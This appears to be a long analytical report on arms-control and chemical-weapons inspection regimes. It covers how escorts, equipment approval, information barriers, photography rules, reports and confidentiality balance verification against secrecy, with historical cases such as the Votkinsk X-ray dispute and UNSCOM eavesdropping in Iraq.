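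Suppose a naval base has a locked room containing code machines. The escorts could cover the machines, let one inspector look in from the door, and allow the team to sample the drains and ventilation ducts. Making nerve agent in the room would probably leave traces there, so clean samples could make the team fairly confident that nobody had done so, without revealing anything about the codes. These measures would be less effective at ruling out a few sealed shells hidden under one of the covers.

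The chemical treaty lets the host decide whether to lift a cover, but START I was stricter. Its *Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol* required an escort to remove part of the cover from a covered object or, if necessary, all of it. If the inspectors still could not rule out that the object was a missile, they could examine it further. This rule was less risky for the host than it would be in a chemical inspection, because missile inspectors were looking for something of a known size and shape. Uncovering a chemical reactor might reveal a commercial secret without showing what the reactor was for.

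The treaty text published by the OPCW also lets hosts manage access during routine inspections of ordinary chemical plants that make none of the listed chemicals. Inspectors there need the host's agreement to read records, and must negotiate how far they may go into other parts of the site. These limits are reasonable for a routine visit to a paint factory, but a government might choose to hide a weapons programme in such a factory because of them. If another state became suspicious, it would have to request a challenge inspection to get inspectors wider access.

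When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its undated guide to challenge inspections, no state had ever requested one, in the United States or anywhere else. Governments have therefore had to learn how managed access works from routine visits and practice inspections.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol also allows managed access, to protect commercial secrets, physical security and information that would help others build nuclear weapons. But it limits the host more firmly than the chemical treaty does, because any arrangement must still let the agency do the work needed to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Under the chemical treaty, a host can meet its duty by making every reasonable effort, even if the inspectors remain unconvinced.

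### Who the escorts are

The United States assigns escort duty to different agencies. At nuclear bases, DTRA escorted the inspectors, and it knew from its own inspections in Russia what inspectors look for. Its slides show that its training course included a mock inspection at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. They also describe coordination with the site's staff as the key to a successful inspection. A badly fitted warhead cover could expose a secret or start a dispute, so the people who handled the missile had to know in advance what they would be asked to do. The Defense Department's Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program also advised military sites and contractors on protecting secrets during inspections.

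At commercial chemical plants, BIS hosts inspections and provides the escorts, including for challenge inspections. Under BIS regulations, the head of its team can agree to extend a challenge inspection beyond 84 hours. But the escorts can't order a private company to let inspectors in. If the owner does not consent, the inspection requires a warrant. The treaty lets a host take account of constitutional limits on searches when it decides how much access to give.

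The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 also requires an FBI special agent to accompany the inspectors on every visit under the act. No one from the Environmental Protection Agency or the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforce pollution and workplace safety rules, may attend. The government must keep the number of its representatives to the minimum necessary.

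The FBI is responsible for catching foreign spies in the United States, which is probably why one of its agents has to be there. The ban on the two regulators presumably reassures companies that a chemical weapons inspection won't lead to a fine for an unrelated problem, such as a leaking drain. Without the ban, a company might hide things from inspectors that have nothing to do with weapons, and look guilty as a result.

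India's law makes escorts compulsory, although the treaty leaves the choice to the state. Under section 19(4) of its Chemical Weapons Convention Act of 2000, an enforcement officer must accompany the inspectors, observe all their verification work, and provide any explanation needed to clear up an ambiguity. India's National Authority CWC, which deals with the treaty, lists five main functions for escorts in its training manual, *Chemical Industry Inspections*: helping the inspection run smoothly, organising travel and lodging, keeping the inspectors within their mandate, protecting the plant's confidential information, and clearing up doubts.

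The last two can conflict, for example when the only document that would settle a question also contains a company's formula. The manual tells escorts to set up a formal process for such disputes, based on the treaty and the decisions of its members. If that fails, the question goes into the inspection report for the two sides to resolve later. Under a condition the manual quotes, the host may protect its secrets but must still demonstrate compliance.

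Indian officials are also supposed to contact the plant before the inspectors arrive. They may suggest which documents to provide and tell the plant how much physical access to give. This helps a manager who has never seen an inspection and might otherwise refuse something the treaty requires. It also lets a dishonest government rehearse a false story with the plant. Ordinary chemical plants get at least 120 hours' notice, which is ample time to do either.

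### Where protection becomes obstruction

The general rules on escorts in the CWC and INFCIRC/153 depend on an escort's effect on the inspection. An escort who spends two hours looking for a key has delayed the inspectors, even if he didn't mean to. But neither text defines how long a delay must be to count as a breach, and inspectors who complained about every ten-minute delay would have little time left to inspect.

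New START relied more on numbers, such as 24 hours to reach the base, five metres from the front section and 15 minutes for each inspector. The negotiators could set them because they knew which objects inspectors would look at and roughly how long it would take. These numbers left less to argue about than the treaty's vaguer language on covers.

Managed access under the CWC requires more judgement, because nobody can know beforehand what a suspected site will contain. The host must allow the greatest degree of access it can and may take the measures it needs to protect national security, but it may not use them to conceal a violation. That prohibition does not help inspectors much during an inspection, because they cannot tell whether a locked door conceals a violation without knowing what is behind it.

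When a host limits access, its duty to offer other proof matters more than the list of protective measures, because inspectors can learn more from what the host offers instead. For example, if the host closes a room but allows samples from the drain and a look from the doorway, inspectors still have a way to answer their question. If it refuses these alternatives too, it has blocked the inspection, even if the secret in the room is real and lawful.

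Even a reasonable restriction can give the host time to get rid of evidence. In June 1996 the head of UNSCOM agreed to special procedures for sites that Iraq considered sensitive, which let only a few inspectors in at first. On 17 September 1997, inspectors seeking access to one such site filmed Iraqi guards moving files, burning documents and tipping ash into a river, according to UNSCOM's chronology. The burned papers may have concerned Saddam's security or weapons, but nobody could check afterwards. New START's freeze on movements addressed this danger for missiles, which are too large to burn or carry out unnoticed. A freeze on paper or computer files would be much harder to enforce.

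None of these agreements lets inspectors force their way into a room. Under New START, a team leader could complain about an escort, just as escorts could complain about inspectors, first on the spot and then in the inspection report. The two governments could then take the complaint to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where they discussed treaty disputes. Chemical weapons inspectors also report how far the host cooperated, and the OPCW's Executive Council reviews the results of challenge inspections. An escort can therefore keep inspectors out of a room for the whole visit, and any consequences for the host depend on how other governments respond.

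## What equipment may inspectors bring and use?

What inspectors can learn depends partly on their instruments. They can find the length of a sealed missile canister with a tape measure, but with an X-ray machine they might also work out the design of the missile inside. The host therefore needs to know that a device cannot collect more than the agreement allows, while the inspectors worry that somebody has rigged it to falsely show compliance.

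Either side could solve its own problem by supplying the device, but that would make the other side's problem worse. Both sides need what the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* calls "equipment authentication", which means satisfying themselves that a device matches an agreed specification, cannot acquire sensitive information and can do only its agreed tasks. Negotiators managed this fairly easily for tape measures, but had far more trouble with anything that contained a computer.

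### Approved lists

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Technical Secretariat draws up a list of equipment, which a conference of all member states must approve. The Secretariat stores the equipment, calibrates it, protects it against tampering, and attaches documents and devices identifying each item as approved. When a team arrives, the host may check the equipment with the inspectors present and exclude any item that doesn't match its description or lacks those documents and devices. The host must admit all other equipment that the Secretariat considers necessary, and the check doesn't extend the deadline for getting the team to the site.

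The host mainly checks that a device is the approved analyser. The treaty does not expressly let the host take the device apart, so it has to trust the Secretariat about what the device does. Most hosts can probably accept this from an organisation they belong to, but it offers little reassurance to a host that believes a rival has infiltrated the Secretariat.

Inspectors may also ask to use equipment already at the site, such as a plant's own scales, and the host must agree if it can. The inspectors, rather than the host, then rely on the other side's equipment.

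New START had no neutral body to look after the equipment, and it gave the host more power. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* let the host impound any item it thought could do something unconnected with the inspection, and keep it until the team left. The two governments could discuss the dispute later, but the team had to work without the item. For INF inspections, the United States and Soviet Union's *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, from December 1989, let the team leader first explain why the inspection required a disputed item. If the escorts remained unconvinced, the team had to leave the item behind, and both sides recorded their views for their governments.

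Modern electronics would be unlikely to pass New START's test, because almost any phone or laptop can record, store and transmit data. Inspectors could bring personal electronics into the country only if the host agreed, and the host examined the devices on every trip. Even then, escorts kept control of the devices, and nobody could use them at the inspection site.

START I reduced the scope for argument by listing what a team could bring, down to the number of plumb bobs. According to the US State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, an American team's allowance for most short visits included:

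- five 30-metre tapes, ten 3-metre tapes and two measuring sticks;
- ten plumb bobs, with two cords to hang them from;
- two cameras with eight packs of film (a Soviet team got two packs);
- a flashlight, a compass, a pocket calculator and a roll of tamper-indicating seals for each inspector.

For visits to count warheads, the list was shorter. It had no cameras, and each American inspector got a single 3-metre tape.

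With a list like this, an official at the airport can check most of the equipment by counting it, and a tape measure cannot secretly record anything. However, lists go out of date. Under New START, a team could substitute an identical item fairly easily, but the two governments had to agree on a similar item through diplomatic channels, and on anything with a new purpose in the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

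Simple tools are also easier for the host to check. Under the INF Treaty, each superpower monitored one of the other's missile plants. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans at Votkinsk used 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner, linked to a computer, to decide whether a vehicle was large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet monitors in Utah used four cameras and a long pole with black and white stripes. The scanner was presumably faster, but the pole needed no technical documents and the Americans could check it with a ruler.

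### Testing the other side's instruments

When inspectors needed electronic devices, negotiators tried to limit what the devices could physically do. Monitors patrolling the fence at Votkinsk could carry their own radios, but only if the radios could operate only on an agreed frequency. The host could examine the radios at any time.

Alternatively, the host could supply the device and let inspectors test it. Both START treaties did this with the satellite receivers used to confirm a missile silo's position, perhaps because inspectors with their own receivers could have mapped the whole base. Four reference points near the airport had known coordinates. The escorts chose one and the inspectors chose another, and the receiver had to be accurate at both to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres north to south. The inspectors then sealed the receiver in a case until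 they reached the silo.

The inspectors also had to trust the reference points. Under START I, the first team to arrive at an airport could bring two receivers and use them beside two of the host's. At least three of the four had to agree on a point's coordinates before it counted. Later teams relied on those coordinates and the host's receivers. A receiver programmed to give a false position only near one silo would still have passed the test. The host would have gained little from this, because the other side's satellites could photograph silos anyway.

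Radiation detectors were harder to agree on because they measured something secret. Votkinsk had assembled both the banned SS-20, which had three warheads, and the permitted SS-25, which had one. The United States feared that the Soviet Union would hide SS-20s in SS-25 canisters. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that a missile with three warheads gives off a different pattern of neutrons from a missile with one, and that inspectors could measure the difference from outside the canister. In the summer of 1989 the Americans took benchmark readings from both types, and their Soviet escorts confirmed them. If a later reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50%, the host had to open the canister. Inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened, so they did not depend entirely on the detector.

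To show that the detectors were harmless, the inspecting side had to bring three. The host chose one to buy and had 30 days to study it before deciding whether to allow the type. The host could also partly dismantle the other two while the inspectors watched, and the inspectors could then test whether they still worked. Between visits, the detectors stayed in tamper-proof containers in a store that neither side could open alone. If the Americans had hidden a recorder in one of the three, the Soviet side would have had one chance in three of buying it and taking it to a laboratory.

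New START applied the same idea in reverse. If the two sides agreed to use the host's detectors, the inspecting side could first buy or examine one of each model.

The US State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment*, another START I annex, required both sides to agree on the fixed field of view of each camera at a monitored factory. Soviet monitors were to send their data home unencrypted so the Americans could see what was leaving the country. The American equipment included data authentication devices, which can show whether anyone has altered a recording. A system with both features lets the host read the data but not alter it undetected.

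### The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk

Neutron counters of this kind reveal little about a missile's design, but an X-ray picture can reveal a lot. At Votkinsk, the United States planned to use a large X-ray machine called CargoScan to scan every railcar that carried a missile and confirm that the missile was an SS-25. In June 1989, almost a year after the monitors arrived, Soviet officials still had not approved CargoScan's technical documents and operating procedures, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

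The memorandum of December 1989 limited the scanner's image to the cylindrical part of the SS-25's second stage, which was 307 cm long, plus a margin of 25 cm at one end and 7 cm at the other. The Soviet side could shield the rest of the missile and put radiation sensors on the railcar to check where the beam had fallen. If an image showed more than that, the Americans had to erase it in front of the Soviet side and scan again. If the scanner broke down and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could normally leave without a scan.

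Two months later, in late February 1990, the two sides were arguing about the scanner anyway. Soviet officials raised concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of magnetic tapes. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector at the plant, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets worried about how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details the scans might reveal.

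On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it. Soviet officials refused because they had not yet agreed that the scanner was ready. The two sides moved the railcar into an inspection building and watched it together for eight days while their governments talked. The factory faced fines for late deliveries, and the Soviet side asked, half joking, whether the Americans would help pay the $27,000 owed so far.

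On 9 March the Soviet side announced that the railcar was leaving. Peterson used a separate treaty right to have the canister opened, and inspectors with flashlights saw three stages, as on an SS-25 (the SS-20 had two). The missile then left without a scan, and two more followed the same day. The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to the Soviet foreign minister. According to the Federation of American Scientists, experts from Washington and Moscow spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and kept the scanner effective. Inspectors were using it on railcars by the end of the month.

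The Soviet side seems to have distrusted the scanning machine, which could produce an image through the casing and store it on tape. It cannot have been trying to hide which missile was inside, because opening the canister let inspectors look along the whole missile, while the scan would have covered only part of it. It is also unlikely to have simply wanted to obstruct the inspectors, since it settled within weeks. The dispute suggests that even when a specification is precise to the centimetre, the host still has to decide whether the machine matches it.

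At the Utah plant, the two governments avoided the problem by not installing an X-ray scanner. Instead, the United States let Soviet monitors directly view and measure every missile stage above an agreed size. This was easier to accept because no one had to prove anything about a machine, but it required the United States to show the stages themselves.

### Analysers that report only listed chemicals

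When a host lets chemical weapons inspectors test a sample only for listed chemicals, the inspectors' software can enforce that limit. Their main instrument, a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, separates the chemicals in a sample, breaks each one into fragments and weighs them. The pattern of weights identifies the chemical.

In a "blinded" mode, the software compares each pattern with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention and shows the inspectors only the matches. If a sample contains 30 chemicals and one is in the library, they see only that chemical's name.

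A blank screen is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the sample contains no chemical weapon, that the instrument is faulty, or that the weapon is not in the library. Inspectors can rule out a fault by first running a sample that contains a known listed chemical, but they cannot fix a gap in the library on the spot. A match can also be wrong, because some pesticides are chemically similar to nerve agents. To check a match, inspectors would want to see the full pattern, which the blinded mode hides.

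The instrument still measures everything, and the software then hides most of it, so a careful host would want to know what data remains on the disk when the inspectors leave.

### Information barriers

An information barrier applies the same principle to nuclear weapons, where even a partial reading may be too much to show. It normally works like this:

1. The two sides agree on a question with a yes-or-no answer. They might ask whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in an object is above a certain number, since plutonium made for weapons contains little plutonium-240.
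2. The host places the object, in a closed container, next to a detector that records its gamma rays.
3. A computer inside a sealed and shielded box calculates the ratio from the energies of the gamma rays.
4. The computer compares the ratio with the agreed number and turns on a green light for yes or a red light for no.
5. The device erases the measurement.

Suppose the agreed number is 9. Plutonium with 94% plutonium-239 and 6% plutonium-240 has a ratio of about 15.7, so the light is green. Plutonium from a power reactor might have a ratio of 2.5, so the light would be red. The inspectors do not see the ratio in either case.

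The sides have to fix the number in advance. If inspectors could change it between measurements, each answer could halve the range of possible values, and after ten answers they would know the ratio to within about a thousandth of the original range. A host should also refuse to let inspectors ask many different questions about one object, since they could combine the answers into a description of it.

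A green light shows only that the object has the agreed property, so a host could present a lump of weapons plutonium and keep the warhead. Inspectors therefore also need seals and cameras to track the object from the missile to where the host dismantles it.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to develop such devices between 1996 and 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to verify that plutonium and uranium removed from the two countries' weapons programmes never returned to those programmes. Ordinary safeguards were unsuitable because the usual measurements of a weapon part would have revealed design secrets to the agency's inspectors, many of whom came from countries without nuclear weapons.

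The engineering went fairly well. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos used an information barrier to measure a real weapon part in front of Russian visitors, who saw only the lights. The Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov built another device with American help. It tested whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than a set amount. The laboratory demonstrated it to Americans in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended.

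The three partners also drafted a model legal agreement, but neither government ever placed any material under it. They had not fully solved the problem of how inspectors could trust the device. Once a device has measured a weapon part, it may still contain secret data, so the host will not let it leave the country and the inspectors cannot check it in their own laboratory. They can test it beforehand on plutonium that is not secret, but that test could miss a hidden switch that lets a dishonest host turn the light green at will.

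### The UK–Norway trials

Britain offered in 2005 to work with other countries on verifying warhead dismantlement, and research with Norway began in 2007, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2012). Hoibraten (2011) describes it as the first collaboration of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. VERTIC, a London verification research group, also took part.

Norway's lack of nuclear weapons made the work more useful, because other states without them may one day want to observe warheads being destroyed. But if a British escort let a Norwegian inspector see part of a warhead's design, both countries could breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also forbids Norway from seeking help to build a weapon. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) therefore made both the host and the inspectors responsible for keeping design information from the inspectors.

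The partners got round this in their first big exercise by swapping roles. In 2009 Norway played "Torland", an imaginary nuclear power, and British inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania" monitored the dismantling there of a mock weapon that contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. No real secret was at risk, and British officials who were used to guarding secrets learned how it felt to be refused them. In 2010 they swapped back, and Britain hosted a visit that focused on how a site's safety and security rules affect inspectors.

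The United Kingdom and Norway also designed an information barrier together, so that neither had to accept a device whose plans it had not seen. The first prototype tested for cobalt. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, which covers the work from 2010 to 2015, reports that a later version compared the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 with a threshold.

A joint design does not prove that the device the inspectors use matches it. One remedy is to build many copies and let the inspectors choose at random which copy to use and which to take home and dismantle. The copies they take home have never been near a warhead, so the host can let them go. Suppose a host supplies ten copies, and the inspectors use one and dismantle five. If the host has rigged one copy, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it and a 50% chance that they will dismantle it and find the rigging. If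 the host has rigged two, the chance that the inspectors will use one and not dismantle the other falls to about 9%, and the chance that they will dismantle at least one rises to about 78%.

Those figures hold only if inspectors who take a device apart recognise the rigging, which is doubtful if the altered part is a modern chip with billions of transistors. Reistad and Elbahtimy, in *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, expect the need to protect secrets to make complete confidence impossible, or at best very hard to achieve. Physicists at Princeton University have since tried to reduce the doubt by building an information barrier around a processor from the 1970s. It has only a few thousand transistors, and nobody could have rigged it at the time for a use that did not yet exist. A chip that old can compare two numbers, but it could not run the software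 inspectors would need to examine a large AI model.

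## Who takes the photographs, keeps the notes and signs the report?

Inspectors can carry what they learn off a site on paper or in their heads. The host has almost complete control over photographs, some over the report, very little over notebooks and none over what inspectors remember.

### Photographs

Under New START, only the host's escorts used the camera. Inspectors could ask for a photograph when they had a question about an object or building that the escorts had not cleared up. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* set out the procedure:

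1. The inspectors and escorts agree on the angle and framing, using the viewfinder or the camera's screen.
2. An escort stands a measuring stick upright against the object to show its scale.
3. The escort takes the picture, with the camera on a tripod, and prints it.
4. The inspectors check that the print is in focus and shows enough detail.
5. The escort prints two more copies for the inspection report. Each carries a description in English and Russian, and the team leader and an escort both sign it.

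The object had to fill at least 80% of the picture's width or height. This gave the inspectors a clear view of it and prevented the photographer from stepping back to include more of the surroundings, such as the building next door. If a 20-metre missile canister fills 80% of the width, the whole picture covers 25 metres, which leaves only 5 metres for the surroundings at both ends combined.

START I had slightly different rules. The inspecting side brought the cameras, but the treaty's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* allowed only the host to use them. The cameras had to produce instant prints, and an escort took two consecutive pictures of each object, one for each side. Inspectors could look through the viewfinder first, according to the equipment annex published by the US State Department, and any test shots belonged to the host. An instant camera normally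 keeps no copy, so both sides could count the pictures and know that no others existed.

By the time of New START, the host supplied a digital camera, a memory card and a printer, so it no longer had to worry about what a rival had hidden inside a camera. But the inspectors received prints, and the photography rules gave them no right to the digital file. On the smallest permitted print, 10 by 15 cm, a 25-metre scene shrinks by a factor of about 167, so lettering 5 cm high comes out 0.3 mm tall. Such a print would show what kind of object the inspectors had seen, but little of the writing on it.

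The procedure also depended on agreement about how to frame the photograph. If an escort rejected every useful angle, team leaders could complain in the report but could not take the photograph themselves.

Chemical weapons inspectors have more control over photographs. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host's representatives also take the pictures, but the inspection team decides whether each one shows what it asked for, and the host must retake any that don't. The team can ask for photographs at any time, not only when a question is unresolved. Each side keeps a copy of every photograph.

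The treaty's general rules set no framing or size for these pictures, which may have to show things as varied as a valve, a label or a stain on the floor. A host worried about what is in the background has to raise the concern on the spot or cover the sensitive object before the picture is taken.

The largest photographs under New START came from exhibitions, where one side showed the other a new type of missile or bomber. If the team leader asked, an escort photographed the weapon without its covers and gave the team one copy, printed at 18 by 24 cm or larger. The host also supplied photographs of the features that distinguished the new type, so that inspectors could compare them with the weapon in front of them. The host could be more generous at an exhibition because it had chosen what to display and prepared the room.

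### Notebooks, copies and papers left on site

Inspectors' papers are inviolable, like diplomats' papers, so a host cannot open a notebook and read it. START I protected papers even when the host had a right to search. If an inspector had to leave the country urgently, escorts could search the person's baggage "except papers".

The same rule covered the monitors who lived beside missile factories. Two of them could travel to their embassy once a week, and the host could search their bags on the way but could not read the documents inside. Embassy staff could also visit each factory twice a year on similar terms. Monitors therefore had a regular, legal way to get their sketches out.

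When monitors first surveyed a factory to plan their equipment, the host's escorts could examine anything the monitors intended to fax and check that it contained no images unrelated to the survey. The escorts could stop a monitor from faxing a drawing, but not from keeping it in a notebook.

Under START I, the monitors' homes and other offices were inviolable, but their operations centre at the factory gate, where they received and stored their data, was not. The host could ask to enter it, and the monitors then had to provide an escort.

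The equipment lists don't limit what inspectors may write down. START I gave American teams three log books for exhibitions of new weapons but listed no notebooks for ordinary short visits, and New START listed none at all. The negotiators are unlikely to have expected ten people to memorise a day's measurements. START I also allowed a team to bring documents intended for the inspection, so paper was evidently acceptable.

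The Chemical Weapons Convention protects an inspection team's papers, "including records", but its general rules don't mention personal notes. Its Confidentiality Annex, which governs how the OPCW handles secrets, forbids inspectors to record anything they come across by chance that has no bearing on compliance. An inspector who notices a company's price list on a desk isn't allowed to copy it down, but the host can't check whether she has because it can't read her notebook.

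At the end of a chemical inspection, the team must give the host copies of the written information and data it is taking away. Read literally, this requirement could cover an inspector's own notes, but she could reply that her papers are inviolable, and the general rules do not settle the question. The host can also ask for copies of any data the Secretariat has gathered about its site. Neither right lets the host stop a document from leaving, but a company can at least find out which of its records are in The Hague.

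The Confidentiality Annex allows photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for one facility to stay there under lock and key. Under INFCIRC/153, if a state considers some design information about a nuclear plant especially sensitive, the IAEA must be prepared to examine it on the state's premises, and the state must keep it available for another look. This protects the drawings from a leak at the IAEA's offices in Vienna, but inspectors who return later need some way to know that they are looking at the same drawings, such as a seal on the cabinet.

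### Measurements that both sides sign

Under START I, an inspector and an escort signed each measurement immediately after taking it, so neither side could later claim that the tape had been misread or produce a different number. New START kept this practice.

The rules also set tolerances for measurements. Under New START, inspectors measured each dimension at least twice and accepted the average if it was within 3% of the host's declared figure. For a missile stage with a declared length of 10 metres, the average could be anywhere from 9.7 to 10.3 metres, so readings of 10.1 and 10.3 metres would pass. START I had been stricter about the readings themselves, which had to be within 1% of each other. The readings in this example are about 2% apart, so the team would have had to measure again.

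New START also rounded dimensions of two metres or more to the nearest 10 cm, which was precise enough to tell missile types apart but kept finer design details out of the record.

Radiation measurements, which the host could use to show that an object on a missile was not nuclear, needed a longer entry. An escort first took two readings of the natural background at least 50 metres from the missile's front section. From their average, N, the two sides calculated a comparison number:

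N + 4√N, rounded up to a whole number

With an average background of 100 counts, the comparison number is 100 + 4 × 10, or 140. The escort then took two readings at a point the inspectors had chosen on the object. If their average was 140 or less, the report stated that the object was not nuclear. The margin allowed for chance variation in neutron counts, so an object that gave off no neutrons would exceed the comparison number about once in 30,000 tests.

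If the average was higher than 140, the report recorded this without declaring the object a warhead. The two governments could then argue about the number in the signed report, and neither inspectors nor escorts had to accuse anyone on the spot.

The report also included a diagram of the object with the measurement point marked. The inspectors had to estimate the object's dimensions by eye because the rules did not allow them to use a tape measure. The host therefore accepted that inspectors would take home a rough idea of its size and shape, but not exact figures.

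### Who writes the report, and when

A START I team had to write its report before it left. The team leader normally gave the escorts a draft within two hours of starting the closing procedures, and the whole process was meant to take about four hours. The report listed the missiles, launchers and other treaty items the team had seen, along with signed measurements, photographs and a diagram of the site. The host could add written comments. Both sides then signed the report, and each kept a copy.

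The official text was in the inspecting side's language, and the host received only an unofficial translation. A Soviet escort might therefore have to sign an English document after checking it against an unofficial Russian version. New START removed this problem by requiring two originals and both languages. Like its predecessor, it limited the report to facts and left room for unresolved questions and any clarifications from the escorts.

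Writing the report on the spot helped both sides. The host knew what the inspectors would officially claim before they flew home, and it could not delay the report by asking for more time to comment. But the inspectors had to sign before their experts at home had looked at anything. If an analyst in Washington noticed something odd in a photograph a week later, the United States had to raise it through diplomatic channels or in the treaty's commission.

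Monitors at missile factories filed monthly reports that included the number of vehicles that had left with declared treaty items, the measurements of the containers inside and any photographs. Thirty people could watch a gate for a month and add only a few pages to the official file. Everything else they had noticed stayed in their memories and private papers.

Chemical weapons inspectors have more time. Within a day of finishing an inspection, they must go through their preliminary findings with the host, in writing and in a standard format. The head of the team signs the document, and the host countersigns to show that it has taken note of the contents, not that it agrees with them. The final report is due within 10 days of the inspection and goes to the host immediately. The host can attach comments, and the report must reach the Director-General, with any comments, within 30 days of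 the inspection.

An inspector who disagrees with the rest of the team can attach separate observations to the report. This makes it harder for a team leader to leave out an awkward finding, but it also lets a host quote one inspector against the others.

If the report leaves something uncertain, the Director-General must ask the state to clarify it. If the uncertainty remains, or the facts suggest a violation, he or she must tell the Executive Council without delay. When an inspection finds nothing wrong, the general rules don't require anyone to send the full report to other governments, which helps protect the company or military base involved.

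A challenge inspection is different because it responds to another state's accusation. The final report goes to every member of the treaty, including the inspected state's rivals. The inspected state therefore sees a draft within 20 days and can identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants kept within the Secretariat. The Secretariat should accept the requested changes where possible, but it makes the final decision. If the inspected state made that decision, it could remove the most damaging paragraph by calling it a trade secret.

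### What happens to the file

The OPCW treats information as confidential if the state it came from asks for this, or if the Director-General thinks a leak could harm that state or the treaty. It classifies this information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. Staff may see it only if they need it for their work, and where possible the Secretariat stores it in a form that does not directly identify the plant.

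Because access depends on need, an inspector whom a state has refused should not normally be able to read a colleague's report on that state. The state must also receive 30 days' notice before the Secretariat clears an employee to see confidential information about it, but the Confidentiality Annex does not let the state veto the clearance.

Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may not publish what it learns from safeguards or pass it to any state, organisation or person. The exceptions are agency staff who need the information for their work and the Board of Governors, which may receive specific information about a state to the extent that the agency's duties require it. The Board's exception is hard to avoid, because the Board has to decide whether a state has broken its agreement. But the Board's members are governments, so a host cannot count on keeping a disputed finding from its rivals.

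### Secrecy after the inspectors go home

OPCW inspectors must not reveal confidential information to unauthorised people, even after they leave the organisation, and must not pass what they learn about one state to another. They also sign individual secrecy agreements, which expire five years after their employment ends, but the duty in the treaty has no end date. The IAEA's statute likewise forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information that they learn through their work.

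The OPCW can discipline an employee who breaks these rules, but it cannot dismiss someone who has already left. For a serious breach, the Director-General can waive the person's immunity so that a court can try the case. The treaty protects the OPCW itself from liability, so a company that loses a formula through an inspector cannot recover the cost from the organisation.

American and Russian inspectors had a different duty under START I, which forbade them to disclose what they had learned without their own government's consent, even after they stopped being inspectors. The host's consent was not required, so the United States could legally have let an American inspector describe a Soviet missile base in a newspaper, although the Soviet Union could then have done the same to the United States. New START also imposed a lifelong ban on public disclosure.

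START I also restricted journalists. They could film inspectors arriving and leaving at the airport, but could interview them only if both governments agreed, and could not go along on an inspection.

None of this stopped an inspector from telling her own government everything. She worked for it, and reporting to it was the purpose of her trip. On the flight home, she could write down whatever she remembered about the base's guards, roads and broken equipment, even if the signed report included none of it. The host's control over the camera made her account less precise, but a trained observer can estimate an object's size fairly well without a tape measure, as inspectors were expected to do for their diagrams under the treaty.

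An international inspector who passed on confidential details from memory would be breaking the rules, but the host would struggle to find out. Suppose an OPCW chemist walks through a control room and sees that a company runs a difficult reaction at 140°C with an unusual catalyst. She takes no photographs or notes, and the report omits the detail because it has nothing to do with weapons. A month later she mentions it to a former colleague at a government laboratory. The company may eventually notice that a competitor has copied its process, but it would have no missing document to trace, and the competitor could have worked out the process independently.

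Few people could walk past several hundred pipes and valves and draw them accurately that evening, so restricting notes and photographs helps protect the layout. A temperature, a supplier's name or the location of an alarm is much easier to remember, and these restrictions can't protect it once an inspector has seen it. The host has to switch off the display or cover the label before the team comes in.

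Bans on disclosure work better against publication than against private reports, because the host can see who wrote a former inspector's memoirs. Preventing publication helps a host even when its main rival already has the information. Russia could not stop American inspectors from telling Washington how a missile base worked, but it still had reason to keep that information from China or a terrorist group.

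## Have these rules kept secrets in practice?

A host can't take back what an inspector remembers, so it matters how often inspections have served as cover for spying. The best-documented case is Iraq in the 1990s, but Iraq had few of the usual protections. It had no right to refuse inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), who could go almost anywhere with their own equipment. The case is therefore better evidence about inspections without the treaty rules than about whether those rules work.

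### Eavesdropping in Iraq

UNSCOM relied mainly on inspectors and technicians whom governments chose and paid. Because Iraq was hiding weapons, UNSCOM also needed intelligence, which only governments could supply. American intelligence appears to have used UNSCOM for two separate eavesdropping operations, one that UNSCOM's leaders knew about and one that they didn't.

In the first, which began in 1996, inspectors used commercial radio scanners to record the coded messages of Iraq's security units. According to Time, Israel's intelligence service supplied scanners and inspectors carried them around the country in backpacks. Lippman and Gellman reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (1999) that inspectors then delivered the recordings by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. By the end of 1997, UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, worried that Iraq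 would catch somebody with a scanner.

UNSCOM wanted to learn how Iraq moved banned weapons to hide them from inspectors, but the units that hid them also guarded Saddam Hussein. Newspapers reported in January 1999 that recordings of these units' communications had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

The evidence for the eavesdropping is strong because the Clinton administration confirmed it. Officials said they had installed equipment at UNSCOM's request to intercept the messages. They had given Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the parts relevant to disarmament and kept other material, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. In Lippman and Goshko's *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (1999), officials described the intelligence as a byproduct of the inspectors' work. The claim about bombing targets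 has weaker support because it came from unnamed people in the office of the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan.

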